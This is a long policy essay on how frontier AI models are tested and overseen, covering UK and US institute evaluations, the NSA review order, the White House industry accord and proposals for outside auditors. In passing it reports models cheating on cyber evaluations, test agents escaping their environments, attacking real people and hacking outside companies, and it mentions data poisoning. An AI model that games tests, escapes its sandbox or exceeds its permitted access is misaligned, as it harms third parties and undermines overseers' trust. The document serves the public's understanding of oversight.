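In 2024 AISI focused on AI's potential to help people carry out chemical, biological and cyber attacks, its effects on society, the risks from models that act by themselves, and the strength of safeguards. CAISI's list is shorter and leaves out effects on society. For each risk, AISI tries to write down how a model's abilities could lead to real harm, then designs tests to fit. If the worry is an inexperienced attacker, testers should phrase their questions as a novice would, perhaps by taking them from recorded conversations between novices and an AI model.

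AISI also wanted to decide in advance which test results would mean a model had crossed a capability threshold. The Seoul ministers had hoped for something similar. AISI described this as a long-term goal, so in the meantime its staff had to judge how worrying each result was.

**Automated tests.** In the quickest tests, the model answers many questions. Another AI model marks the answers using a guide written by experts, and AISI calibrates these marks against human scores. In other tests, the model acts as an agent and is given tools to work through a task with many steps. In a "capture the flag" exercise, for example, the agent has to find a hidden piece of text in a target computer system. Scoring is easy because the agent either finds the text or doesn't.

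Testers try to draw out a model's best performance by rewording their instructions, giving the model extra training or building better software around it, a process called elicitation. AISI uses separate tasks for elicitation and scoring, since a model tuned on the test questions would look better than it is. Scores can also mislead when models cheat, and in July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. AISI advised against making strong claims based on automated tests alone.

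Specialists in a field next probe the model themselves. They may take it through the known steps of a particular crime, or give it a broad goal such as "make a lot of money" and see how far it gets. This expert probing reveals much more about how the model might help a real person, but it takes so much labour that the experts usually try each scenario only once. AISI can also run a human uplift study, which compares people with and without the model's help, as in the invented example of Larkfield's biology trial.

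AISI can't do all of this for every model, so it planned to start with light, automated tests, which take a few days to run and up to two weeks including checking and reporting. If those showed a worrying jump in ability, it would spend another week or two on tailored tests and some expert probing. The most serious cases would get full expert red-teaming and perhaps an uplift study, lasting several weeks. The plan is weakest at the start, because the deeper tests may never happen if the light ones miss a dangerous ability. AISI listed this as an open scientific question.

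CAISI can call on specialists elsewhere in the US government. The Department of Commerce told it to coordinate with other agencies, including the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies. CAISI does this partly through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies that it convenes to work on the national security risks of AI. Evaluators from across the government may join the tests, and they regularly give feedback through the taskforce. The agreements with companies also allow testing in classified environments.

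Suppose Larkfield gave CAISI a copy of Larkfield 3. A government weapons specialist could ask it about a step whose difficulty is secret, and judge whether the answer would help. Nobody at Larkfield would need to see the question. The company might learn only that the model gave serious help and that its filter should cover a certain subject. This secrecy would make it hard for Larkfield's engineers to check the finding or confirm that they had fixed the problem. NIST describes the center as leading unclassified evaluations, so the secret part of the work presumably depends heavily on other agencies.

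The testers tell the company what they found, and the company decides what to do about it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities in this way. Neither institute certifies models, so a test does not end in a pass or a fail.

How much the public learns from these tests varies. The trade association techUK (2024) reported that AISI would not disclose detailed results or methods, to prevent manipulation. A company that knew the exact questions could train its model to do well on them. AISI has nevertheless published several evaluations of named American models. Most of the model assessments that NIST lists among CAISI's publications are of Chinese models, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. Anyone can download those two, so CAISI didn't need an agreement to test them.

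Testing can itself do harm. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people during one of its cyber evaluations. The institute had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and they misused it in a small number of runs, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. By October 1 it had tightened the internet controls, introduced live monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests, and it could resume most of the work. It made these changes within weeks, which supports the claim that voluntary arrangements are flexible. AISI also decided for itself when its testing was safe enough to restart, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence agency.

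### The Zero Energy test

On December 1, 2026, AISI published an evaluation of three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, the hardest cyber range it has made. A cyber range is a simulated computer network built for attack exercises. AISI had built an earlier one, The Last Ones, to resemble a small, weakly defended company network. After Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, AISI consulted the NCSC and made a series of harder ranges. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no planted way in, so a model has to find weaknesses that the designers did not intend.

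GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, without human help. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs out of 12. This is unlikely to be luck, because a model that broke in only three times out of four would have about a 3% chance of 12 successes in a row.

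The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). At that price, a criminal with an unprotected copy of the model could afford to attack many companies.

Thesis9 also pointed out the test's limits. Nobody was defending the simulated network, whereas a large company might have staff who would notice an intruder during those five hours. AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the result measures their capability rather than what a member of the public could get them to do. A mistake in the setup also gave the model a head start, which is the most awkward limit for AISI because it made the range easier than the designers intended. The older model still didn't solve the range, however, so it evidently remained difficult.

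The NCSC responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now, Constantin reported. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), an AFP story in Geo News, reports that the speed of progress surprised AISI itself. AISI can no longer use its hardest range to tell which of the two newest models is the better hacker, since both solve it every time.

The evaluation illustrates both the benefits of company consent and the gaps it leaves. AISI could not easily have measured the models' full hacking ability if OpenAI's safeguards had been blocking its requests. But AISI tested only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy. It expects to test other companies' models in future.

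### Testing together

The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly, share research and access, and allow staff exchanges. Together they tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before deployment, and published the results in November and December 2024. Joint testing reduces duplicated work for companies. It also gives the British institute a role in testing American models, which the Seoul commitments did not guarantee.

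The partnership continued after both institutes changed their names. In July 2026 the institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it was worse at hacking than the leading closed American models.

The wider network of institutes has also held joint exercises. In July 2025, AISI reported on one in which members worked on how to test AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. Agents are harder to test than chatbots because their mistakes may come in the middle of a task. An agent might book a trip correctly but send the traveller's passport number to the wrong hotel along the way, and a tester who checked only the booking would miss the leak. The exercise aimed to improve testing methods rather than rank models, so it gave governments better tests but did not establish whether any company's agent was safe.

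### Shared research and standards

Most of the agreements cover research as well as testing. Microsoft and NIST plan to develop shared datasets and procedures so that another tester can repeat an assessment and get a comparable result. AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute studied data poisoning, in which an attacker slips harmful material into a model's training text, and concluded in 2025 that it may be easier than people had believed. Cooperation probably has its clearest advantage over compulsion in joint research, because it is much harder for a law to make scientists have good ideas than to make a company hand over a model.

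AISI also runs the Alignment Project, which funds outside research on keeping advanced AI under human control. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reported that OpenAI was giving about £5.6 million and that Microsoft was contributing too. This brought the total to more than £27 million, for 60 projects in eight countries. The money is useful, but it means AISI tests the products of companies that help pay for one of its programmes.

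The institutes give away some of their tools. Several other national institutes use Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations, as do independent evaluators, including some in the United States, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. In June 2026 AISI released more of its software in an "engineering playbook" for anyone from a single researcher to an organisation building a testing platform from scratch.

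CAISI has done more of the formal work on standards, as you would expect of a part of NIST. It has published advice for evaluators on the statistics of test results, a review of how organisations monitor AI systems after release, and practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. A draft on measuring how much AI improves people's performance, the question in Larkfield's biology trial, is open for public comment until February 22, 2027. These standards are voluntary, but the government can give them some force as a customer. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to help evaluate AI at the point of purchase.

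Britain is moving in the same direction. In September 2026 the prime minister promised to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely. In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warned that progress had outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk, and that dangers were now appearing while models were still in development. AISI wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" and would work out best practice with the companies, and that this work could later inform formal standards.

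Companies know best which controls are practical, so their help should make the standards more usable. Helping also gives them a chance to keep out expensive requirements. In discussing CAISI's agreements, SecureWorld similarly warned that voluntary processes tend to reflect the interests of the companies that help shape them.

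## The case for review led by national security agencies

CAISI, part of an agency that develops standards, led the American government's testing of AI models until mid-2026. That changed after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April. Models like Mythos can discover thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, and could show attackers easy targets faster than defenders can fix them, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, urgently summoned Wall Street chief executives to warn them, according to O'Brien's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026). In June, President Trump gave the central role in reviewing such models to the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects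 the government's most sensitive networks.

### Secret knowledge and a head start

Supporters of this arrangement consider a model that can hack a bank or a power station a national security matter, whatever its maker built it for. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared the order's treatment of such models to how governments monitor lasers, sensors and aircraft electronics, which have both civilian and military uses.

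Much of the expertise needed to judge a hacking tool is secret, as it is for chemical weapons. An NSA specialist may know whether the model's method would work against a real foreign network, or whether a hostile state already uses the same one. If the NSA published its test questions, it could reveal some of that knowledge. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, has criticised the administration's secrecy, but he acknowledged in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* that there may be good reasons to classify the test itself.

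This is a good argument for involving the NSA but a weaker one for putting it in charge, because CAISI could already call on such specialists through the TRAINS Taskforce.

The main argument for reviewing models before release is that it gives defenders time to fix their systems. Suppose thousands of hospitals use a program with a hidden flaw. If a powerful model is released to everyone at once, the program's maker and a criminal gang might find the flaw on the same day. If the maker gets the model six weeks earlier, it can write a patch and the hospitals can install it. Anthropic had already tried this with Mythos, holding back the public release while selected organisations used a preview to repair their systems.

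The head start helps only organisations that can use it. Jam Kraprayoon, a researcher at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), pointed out that many hospitals have tight budgets and small security teams, and that giving them a powerful model won't make them secure. *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI*, by Rosen and O'Brien, collects this and other comments from the institute's staff, who mostly welcomed the order.

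There is also an argument for having a settled procedure of any kind. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) says that without one, officials would still get access to models, but through back channels and on terms that changed from case to case. After a serious AI-driven attack, a White House under pressure would have to improvise and would probably overreach. I think this is the most persuasive argument for the order, though it depends on officials following the procedure.

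### What the order provides

Most of Executive Order 14409 concerns the government's own defences. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening military and civilian networks. It also gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse where companies and agencies could coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute patches. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called section 3, which covers the review of models, the most consequential part for AI developers.

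Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests, for models' hacking abilities. A model that passes a set threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA and the military. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has a consulting role in designing the system, but the director does not have to consult it when deciding whether a model qualifies.

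The wording is somewhat unclear about what the director determines. Literally, it says the director determines the threshold. Rosen and O'Brien took it to mean that the director decides on each model, while the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) concluded that the director does both. On that reading, the same official sets the standard and applies it, and no outside expert could catch a mistake.

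The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. The framework lets a developer ask whether a model it is building counts as covered. The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together to help protect critical infrastructure such as power and banking.

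News reports often described the 30 days as a period before public release, but the order places them before the release to partners. It doesn't specify how long partners should then have the model before the public does, although giving them time to make repairs is much of the reason for the delay.

Suppose Larkfield, the invented company that signed the Seoul commitments, builds a model that is very good at finding software flaws. It plans to give the model to a few banks on May 1 and to the public on June 1. The NSA runs its benchmark and tells Larkfield that the model is covered, perhaps without revealing the score, since the agencies share assessments only "as appropriate". Larkfield can refuse to go further, and the order sets no penalty for this. If it agrees, the government can have the model from April 1. Officials might spend April searching federal systems for flaws and discussing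 with Larkfield which banks and utilities should get the model next.

If the NSA decides on April 25 that Larkfield's safeguards are too weak, the order gives it no power to postpone the May release. Theo Bearman of IAPS wanted the final framework to set clear expectations for how companies would act on such findings before passing a model on.

Section 3 also rules out using its provisions to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This was a limited concession because, as Just Security pointed out, the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system without authority from an existing law or a new one from Congress.

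### From 90 days to 30

The idea became public in early May. The New York Times reported that officials were discussing a working group of executives and civil servants to design a formal review, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release*. In Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), sources at the leading companies said they were cooperating, partly to avoid "more draconian steps".

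Trump was due to sign an order on May 21 at a ceremony with technology executives. The White House called it off about three hours beforehand, when some guests were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the text and didn't want to endanger America's lead over China.

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, had lobbied against the order. He argued that companies were already cooperating, that reviews would slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary system might one day become compulsory, according to Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI also spoke to Trump in the hours before the cancellation, but not what they said. Gizmodo also mentioned a less principled reason for the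 cancellation, that several chief executives couldn't attend and planned to send deputies.

Days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had pushed in the other direction, urging the president to require testing of advanced models. Bessent reportedly wanted the order signed. His influence may explain why the Treasury got the clearinghouse, which seemed a better fit for CISA or NIST.

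The draft that Gizmodo published would have given the government up to 90 days with a model. An industry source told Axios that it was unclear whether companies could share a model with allied countries for testing during that time. The issue came up again in September, when the White House asked for American reviews to come before AISI's, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

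Senior aides then persuaded Trump that he could not put off a framework indefinitely, according to *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, an account reposted by the University of Georgia. He signed the order on June 2 without a ceremony. It shortens the review to 30 days but is otherwise nearly identical to the May draft, including the ban on licensing. Sacks called the shorter review a "game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases.

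That is true only if the review overlaps with work the company would be doing anyway. Thirty days also leaves testers little time. It would barely cover the light and tailored tests in AISI's 2024 plan, and not the deeper work AISI reserved for the most serious cases. The NSA may work faster, but it also has to share the 30 days with officials who want to use the model to find flaws in the government's own systems. Bearman noted that some outside evaluators had already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies gave them.

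### The August framework

On August 3 a White House official told Reuters that the administration had finalised its tests (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The subject had become more urgent the week before, when Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests. Shortly before that, OpenAI had reported that one of its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face.

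Officials went through the framework with the industry the next day. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies at the meeting, and that those present agreed to the arrangement. The White House had still not published the framework by mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), so what outsiders know comes from people who attended or heard about the meetings.

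Their fullest account is in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". During the 30 days, the government would keep models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them and log everyone who did. These rules address a danger the Congressional Research Service had warned about in July, that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target.

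Several officials from across the administration would conduct the review, rather than a single agency. They encouraged companies to submit models close to their finished form, which makes the test more realistic because the government examines almost exactly what customers will get. But officials then see the model late, when changing it is expensive, and may never see one that a company keeps for its own use. Joe O'Brien of IAPS had urged the NSA to include such internal models, since companies use their most capable systems internally long before releasing them.

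The framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the same exemption. The exemption fits badly with the argument for giving defenders a head start. Defenders need the warning more for open models, because nobody can recall a model from the people who have downloaded it, whereas the maker of a closed model can add filters or withdraw it if it turns out to be too dangerous.

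A practical defence of the exemption is that the strongest open models have mostly come from Chinese companies that would be unlikely to submit them to the NSA. But that doesn't justify letting an American company avoid review by releasing its model openly. The administration was later considering extending review to open models, according to The Daily Signal.

### Who counts as a trusted partner

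Before the order, AI companies chose for themselves who got early access to their best hacking models. Anthropic shared Mythos through Project Glasswing, whose members included large technology firms and banks. On the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic announced another 150 organisations. OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak.

The order made the choice joint but didn't specify who would decide if the two sides disagreed. In July, CNBC reported that the government would now have to approve the partner lists. It would do so through Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse for software flaws, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. A White House official replied that participation was voluntary and that the government did not "provide approvals for AI releases". The reply didn't fully address CNBC's report, which was about early access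 to models rather than permission to release them.

Membership is valuable because a bank with early access can repair its systems before its rivals know what to look for, and a security firm can adapt its products. The law firm Wilson Sonsini cautioned that partners might also have to disclose sensitive information and agree to keep working with the government. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* called membership possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America" and described widespread uncertainty about the programme. In August, it was unclear whether any foreign government could qualify, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

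A published list would not remove all of the difficulty. Each new partner is another place from which a model could leak, but organisations left out cannot prepare before the model's eventual release. Officials have to decide whom to include, and Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, admitted that this lets officials pick winners and losers. The Federation of American Scientists proposed that NIST publish criteria based on what an organisation does. A regional electricity company could then at least find out whether it was eligible and challenge a refusal that seemed politically motivated.

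### Hacking and the other risks

The benchmark measures only hacking. Bearman argued that the NSA should also consider whether a model could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or carry out AI research by itself. Otherwise the government might learn of those abilities too late. The "national security risks" in the August framework could include them, but the framework does not define the term.

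The White House presented the narrow scope as deliberate. "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models," it wrote on the day of the signing, adding that such overreach would chill free speech and innovation. CAISI still tests for biological and chemical risks under its own agreements.

Another reason to be careful about simply adding subjects to the benchmark is that a month's warning is less useful against some threats than against hacking, where defenders can patch software. Nobody can make people immune to a new pathogen in a month, so giving hospitals early access to a model that could help design one would do little. The useful responses would be stronger safeguards or a decision not to release the model, and the order gives the government no power to require either.

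### Too few testers

Frazier and Rozenshtein doubted that CAISI had the resources to examine every model it might receive. They cited Chilson's observation that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, about six models would be under review at any time if each review took 90 days, and about two if each took 30. The shorter review would reduce the queue, but testers would have to examine the same number of models with a third of the time for each.

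The Congressional Research Service noted that the order relies on existing budgets and that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse for the 2027 fiscal year. The administration sought to address the staff shortage by expanding a federal hiring programme for cybersecurity specialists. Joe O'Brien welcomed this but warned that hiring and security clearance move "at the speed of bureaucracy", and suggested a reserve of experts who already had clearance.

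Outside testers could take on some of the work. The Federation of American Scientists recommended federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure buildings and don't depend on AI companies for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. This looks like a sensible compromise because it would add staff and a second opinion without publishing the secret tests.

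### How voluntary the review is

Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, objected that a developer can't decline the label, even though it can decline to hand over a model. The NSA assigns the label using a test the developer can't see or contest. But the NSA would need a company's help to test most unreleased models, so the complaint applies mainly to models already on sale or in the government's hands. An article in Tech Policy Press suggested adding a public screen based on computing power or capability, as the government does with export controls on chips. A developer would then know whether to expect a review, while the detailed tests stayed secret.

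Juan Londoño of the libertarian-leaning Cato Institute called the order a step in the right direction, but worried that the NSA director's discretion would let the government "weaponize" the process against companies it was in conflict with. He was thinking of Anthropic, which was then in a legal dispute with the Pentagon.

Others think the review is already compulsory in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* both described it as a de facto licensing regime, although the two think tanks usually sit on opposite sides of American politics. Both cited events in June, when the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable model from the public and OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

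The administration maintains that companies take part by choice, and the text of the order supports this. But the ban on licensing covers only section 3, and section 5 leaves intact agencies' powers under other laws. These include export control, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order. A developer that wants to refuse a review therefore has to consider what else the government could do to it. The developer would also get little help from the order in court, because section 5 states that the order creates no rights enforceable against the United States.

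## The case for self-regulation checked by outside auditors

The June order lets officials examine some models before release. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on September 29, 2026, leaves safety to the companies and asks them to hire outsiders to check their work. In the title, "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI and doesn't mean machines far beyond human ability (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

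Eight months earlier, a group of researchers had proposed a private profession of auditors for frontier AI companies. Both plans would send an outside auditor into the companies, but the White House trusts the companies to police themselves, while the researchers want auditors because they think nobody should have to take a company's word.

### Why the White House prefers self-policing

Trump called the accord "morally binding", compared it to "a constitution" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. David Sacks, his AI adviser, wrote on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. The accord doesn't require officials to see a model before release, so it avoids the delays Sacks had feared from the May draft of the executive order. Robles (2026), in *White House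 unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president also praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

As part of the administration's argument, Trump told reporters that frontier models are complex and that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). A company's engineers do know more about its models than a visiting inspector could. But that counts equally against the outside auditors whom the accord asks companies to bring in.

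Congress has also been slow. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the principles of an earlier House task force on AI, and that consensus was hard to reach. Six executives can agree to a short pact much faster. Trump expects the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA to deal with people who misuse AI. Duball noticed that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that mislead their customers.

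The accord followed a series of failures at the companies that were to police themselves. Since the summer's disclosures by Anthropic and OpenAI, Anthropic's count of break-ins by its models had reached four, and Meta had reported a testing incident. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, OpenAI's managers didn't act on a danger its staff had seen. More monitoring alone wouldn't fix that, but giving staff a way to raise warnings with the board might.

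Not all the signatories regard the accord as sufficient. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta each called it a start, whereas Basu thought Sacks was treating it as "mission accomplished". According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, which uses another of the accord's official names, Londoño (2026) welcomed it as "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but thought it left questions open.

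### Why some researchers want an audit profession

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) noted in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than company accounts, consumer products or food. They wrote that outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given how poorly that has worked in other industries.

Brundage and colleagues argue that making companies publish more would not be enough, because many of the important details are legitimately secret and take an expert to interpret. A company that published exactly how its filters work, for example, would help people get around them. Financial auditors solved a similar problem by reading confidential records and publishing a conclusion that investors can rely on. Brundage and colleagues want both commercial and non-profit auditors to do the same for AI.

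Supporters prefer a private auditing profession partly because they don't want to depend entirely on governments for expertise, staff and speed. They also expect a commercial benefit. For example, a hospital that is unsure whether to use a model for patient records could read an auditor's conclusion instead of the developer's marketing.

The paper recommends an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit American listed companies. This body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Governments would also require audits when they buy AI, with stricter requirements in fields such as health and defence. The proposal therefore differs from self-regulation as the White House understands it. The paper's many contributors include staff of METR, the Foundation for American Innovation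 and the Abundance Institute, though contributing did not mean endorsing every claim.

The companies see a more limited role for outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, published an account of how its members use third-party assessments. The forum accepts that outsiders bring independence and specialised skills, but says their assessments can only complement a company's own safety processes and "do not replace" them. Developers decide when to bring assessors in and how deeply to involve them. The account also leaves out "broader AI auditing practices", which make up most of what Brundage and colleagues ask for.

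These differences would matter most when an auditor reports that a company's controls don't work. Under the accord, the company's own staff and board deal with the finding. Under the researchers' plan, customers, insurers and investors would also learn the auditor's conclusion, but not necessarily all the evidence, and could stop doing business with the company.

### The accord's four layers

The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Later official statements list SpaceX, which owns xAI. All six had already signed the Seoul commitments. Microsoft and Amazon, which also signed at Seoul, are not on the list.

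*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of controls and audits in the accord for companies that train and deploy frontier models.

Companies should use internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Companies should also make sure that models don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. The call for monitoring during training is firmer than the Seoul text, which asked for risk assessment during training "as appropriate".

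A separate internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that someone fixes the problems they reveal. The White House described this team as "empowered", according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The accounts of the accord don't explain what powers the team would have, such as whether it could stop a training run.

Next, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work. Because the wording allows either one, companies could hire someone who only tests models.

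Finally, an independent committee of the board of directors oversees the arrangement. It receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of checkers, and makes sure the company fixes what they find. The checkers can therefore bypass a chief executive who wants to ship a product, if the committee's members are willing to confront that executive.

Suppose Larkfield signs the accord. Its engineers write software that raises an alarm whenever an AI agent contacts an outside computer during a test. The internal team checks the alarm by making a few forbidden connections itself. The external auditor picks 50 days at random, compares the network records with the alarms, and discovers that on nine of those days an engineer had switched the alarm off to speed up a training run. The auditor tells the board committee, which asks the chief executive to find out who approved this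 and has the alarm restored.

Each layer caught something the one before it could have missed. But Larkfield chose the auditor and could have limited the audit to the alarm's design. None of the four layers requires Larkfield to publish the finding or delay a release, and none sets a risk threshold. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which might fill some of these gaps.

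Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complained that the accord doesn't define who may carry out the assessments or what makes an assessor independent. Two developers could therefore both keep the promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but the complaint follows from the accord's wording.

### The December deadlines

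The accord had no dates until December 3, 2026, when the six companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. That evening the White House published the companies' commitments on X. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists five of them.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to |
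|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have independent directors meet as a committee and check whether the company is keeping to the accord |

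The last commitment is the weakest because each company only "will aim to have" the committee meet by that date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies committed more firmly to the minimum standards, but these are internal, so one company's minimum could be well below another's.

Awkwardly, companies must hire an auditor a month before they need any standards to be audited against. A board committee that meets on January 31 may have little to review beyond the standards and the auditor's contract. As Stan pointed out, there is no deadline for finishing an audit.

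The statement also gives the auditor's job as "to monitor model safety", while the accord calls for the auditor to assess whether the company's controls work. Monitoring a model would be closer to what AISI and CAISI already do. A company could hire a testing firm in December and satisfy the statement without anyone checking whether its managers act on warnings.

In *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, Faisal (2026) reported that the year-end commitments include plans for handling cybersecurity and biosecurity risks, and that the Frontier Model Forum will relay messages between the task force and the companies. The accord has no penalties for missing a deadline.

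### What a full audit would examine

Brundage and colleagues envision auditors who would check a developer's claims and compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. These auditors would need deep and secure access to nonpublic information.

The audit would cover four kinds of risk. People may deliberately misuse a model, for example to carry out cyber-attacks. The model may behave in ways its makers didn't intend, by making errors or pursuing the wrong goal. Thieves may steal the model or its users' data. The paper's fourth category is social harm that emerges from use, such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm. The White House Accord doesn't mention theft or social harm in its four layers, although a company could include both.

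An auditor would look at the whole company rather than one model at a time, examining its software, its computing hardware and how its managers make decisions. The paper warns against "abstraction errors", in which someone tests one part in isolation and draws a conclusion about the whole. A model can do damage without reaching the public, if a foreign spy copies it or if the company's own engineers give it too much freedom.

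This takes many kinds of evidence, and the paper lists model internals, training processes, records of how the company allocates its computing power, governance records and staff interviews. Computing records are useful because training a large model takes a lot of computing power, so an unexplained gap might point to a model the auditor hasn't heard about. To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system might also summarise documents that are too sensitive for any outsider to read.

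The Frontier Model Forum describes several methods that an auditor could use on a company's test results. An auditor could apply them, for example, to Larkfield's claim that its filter is safe because it stopped 97 of 100 attempts to get help with a biological weapon.

In a replication, the assessor repeats the same 100 attempts to see whether the result is the same. The forum notes that this often reveals scoring errors, or models that respond very differently to slightly different wording. In a methodology review, the assessor checks whether the 100 attempts resemble what a real attacker would do. If Larkfield's staff wrote them all in polite English in one afternoon, 97 successes are weak evidence.

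The assessor might then carry out a holistic review, which examines the reasoning from the test result to the decision to release. Larkfield has treated a 3% failure rate as low, but an attacker can keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 3% chance of getting through, someone who tried 50 times would have about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. Larkfield would need another safeguard, such as banning accounts after a few suspicious requests, before it could call the risk acceptable. The assessor could also ignore Larkfield's tests and invent new attacks, which the forum calls a robustness assessment.

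The forum acknowledges that these methods have limits. Documents describe how a company intended a system to work, so an assessor who reads only documents may miss how it works in practice. An assessor could not use any of these methods to determine whether Larkfield's filter was running for every customer last Tuesday, because that would require the company's operating records.

Auditors' conclusions also go out of date. A company may change its model or the software around it every few days, so Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it applies and to expire when those conditions no longer hold. They suggest that auditors occasionally examine slow-changing matters, such as safety culture, in depth and also conduct reviews after major releases or accidents. Automated checks would run continuously.

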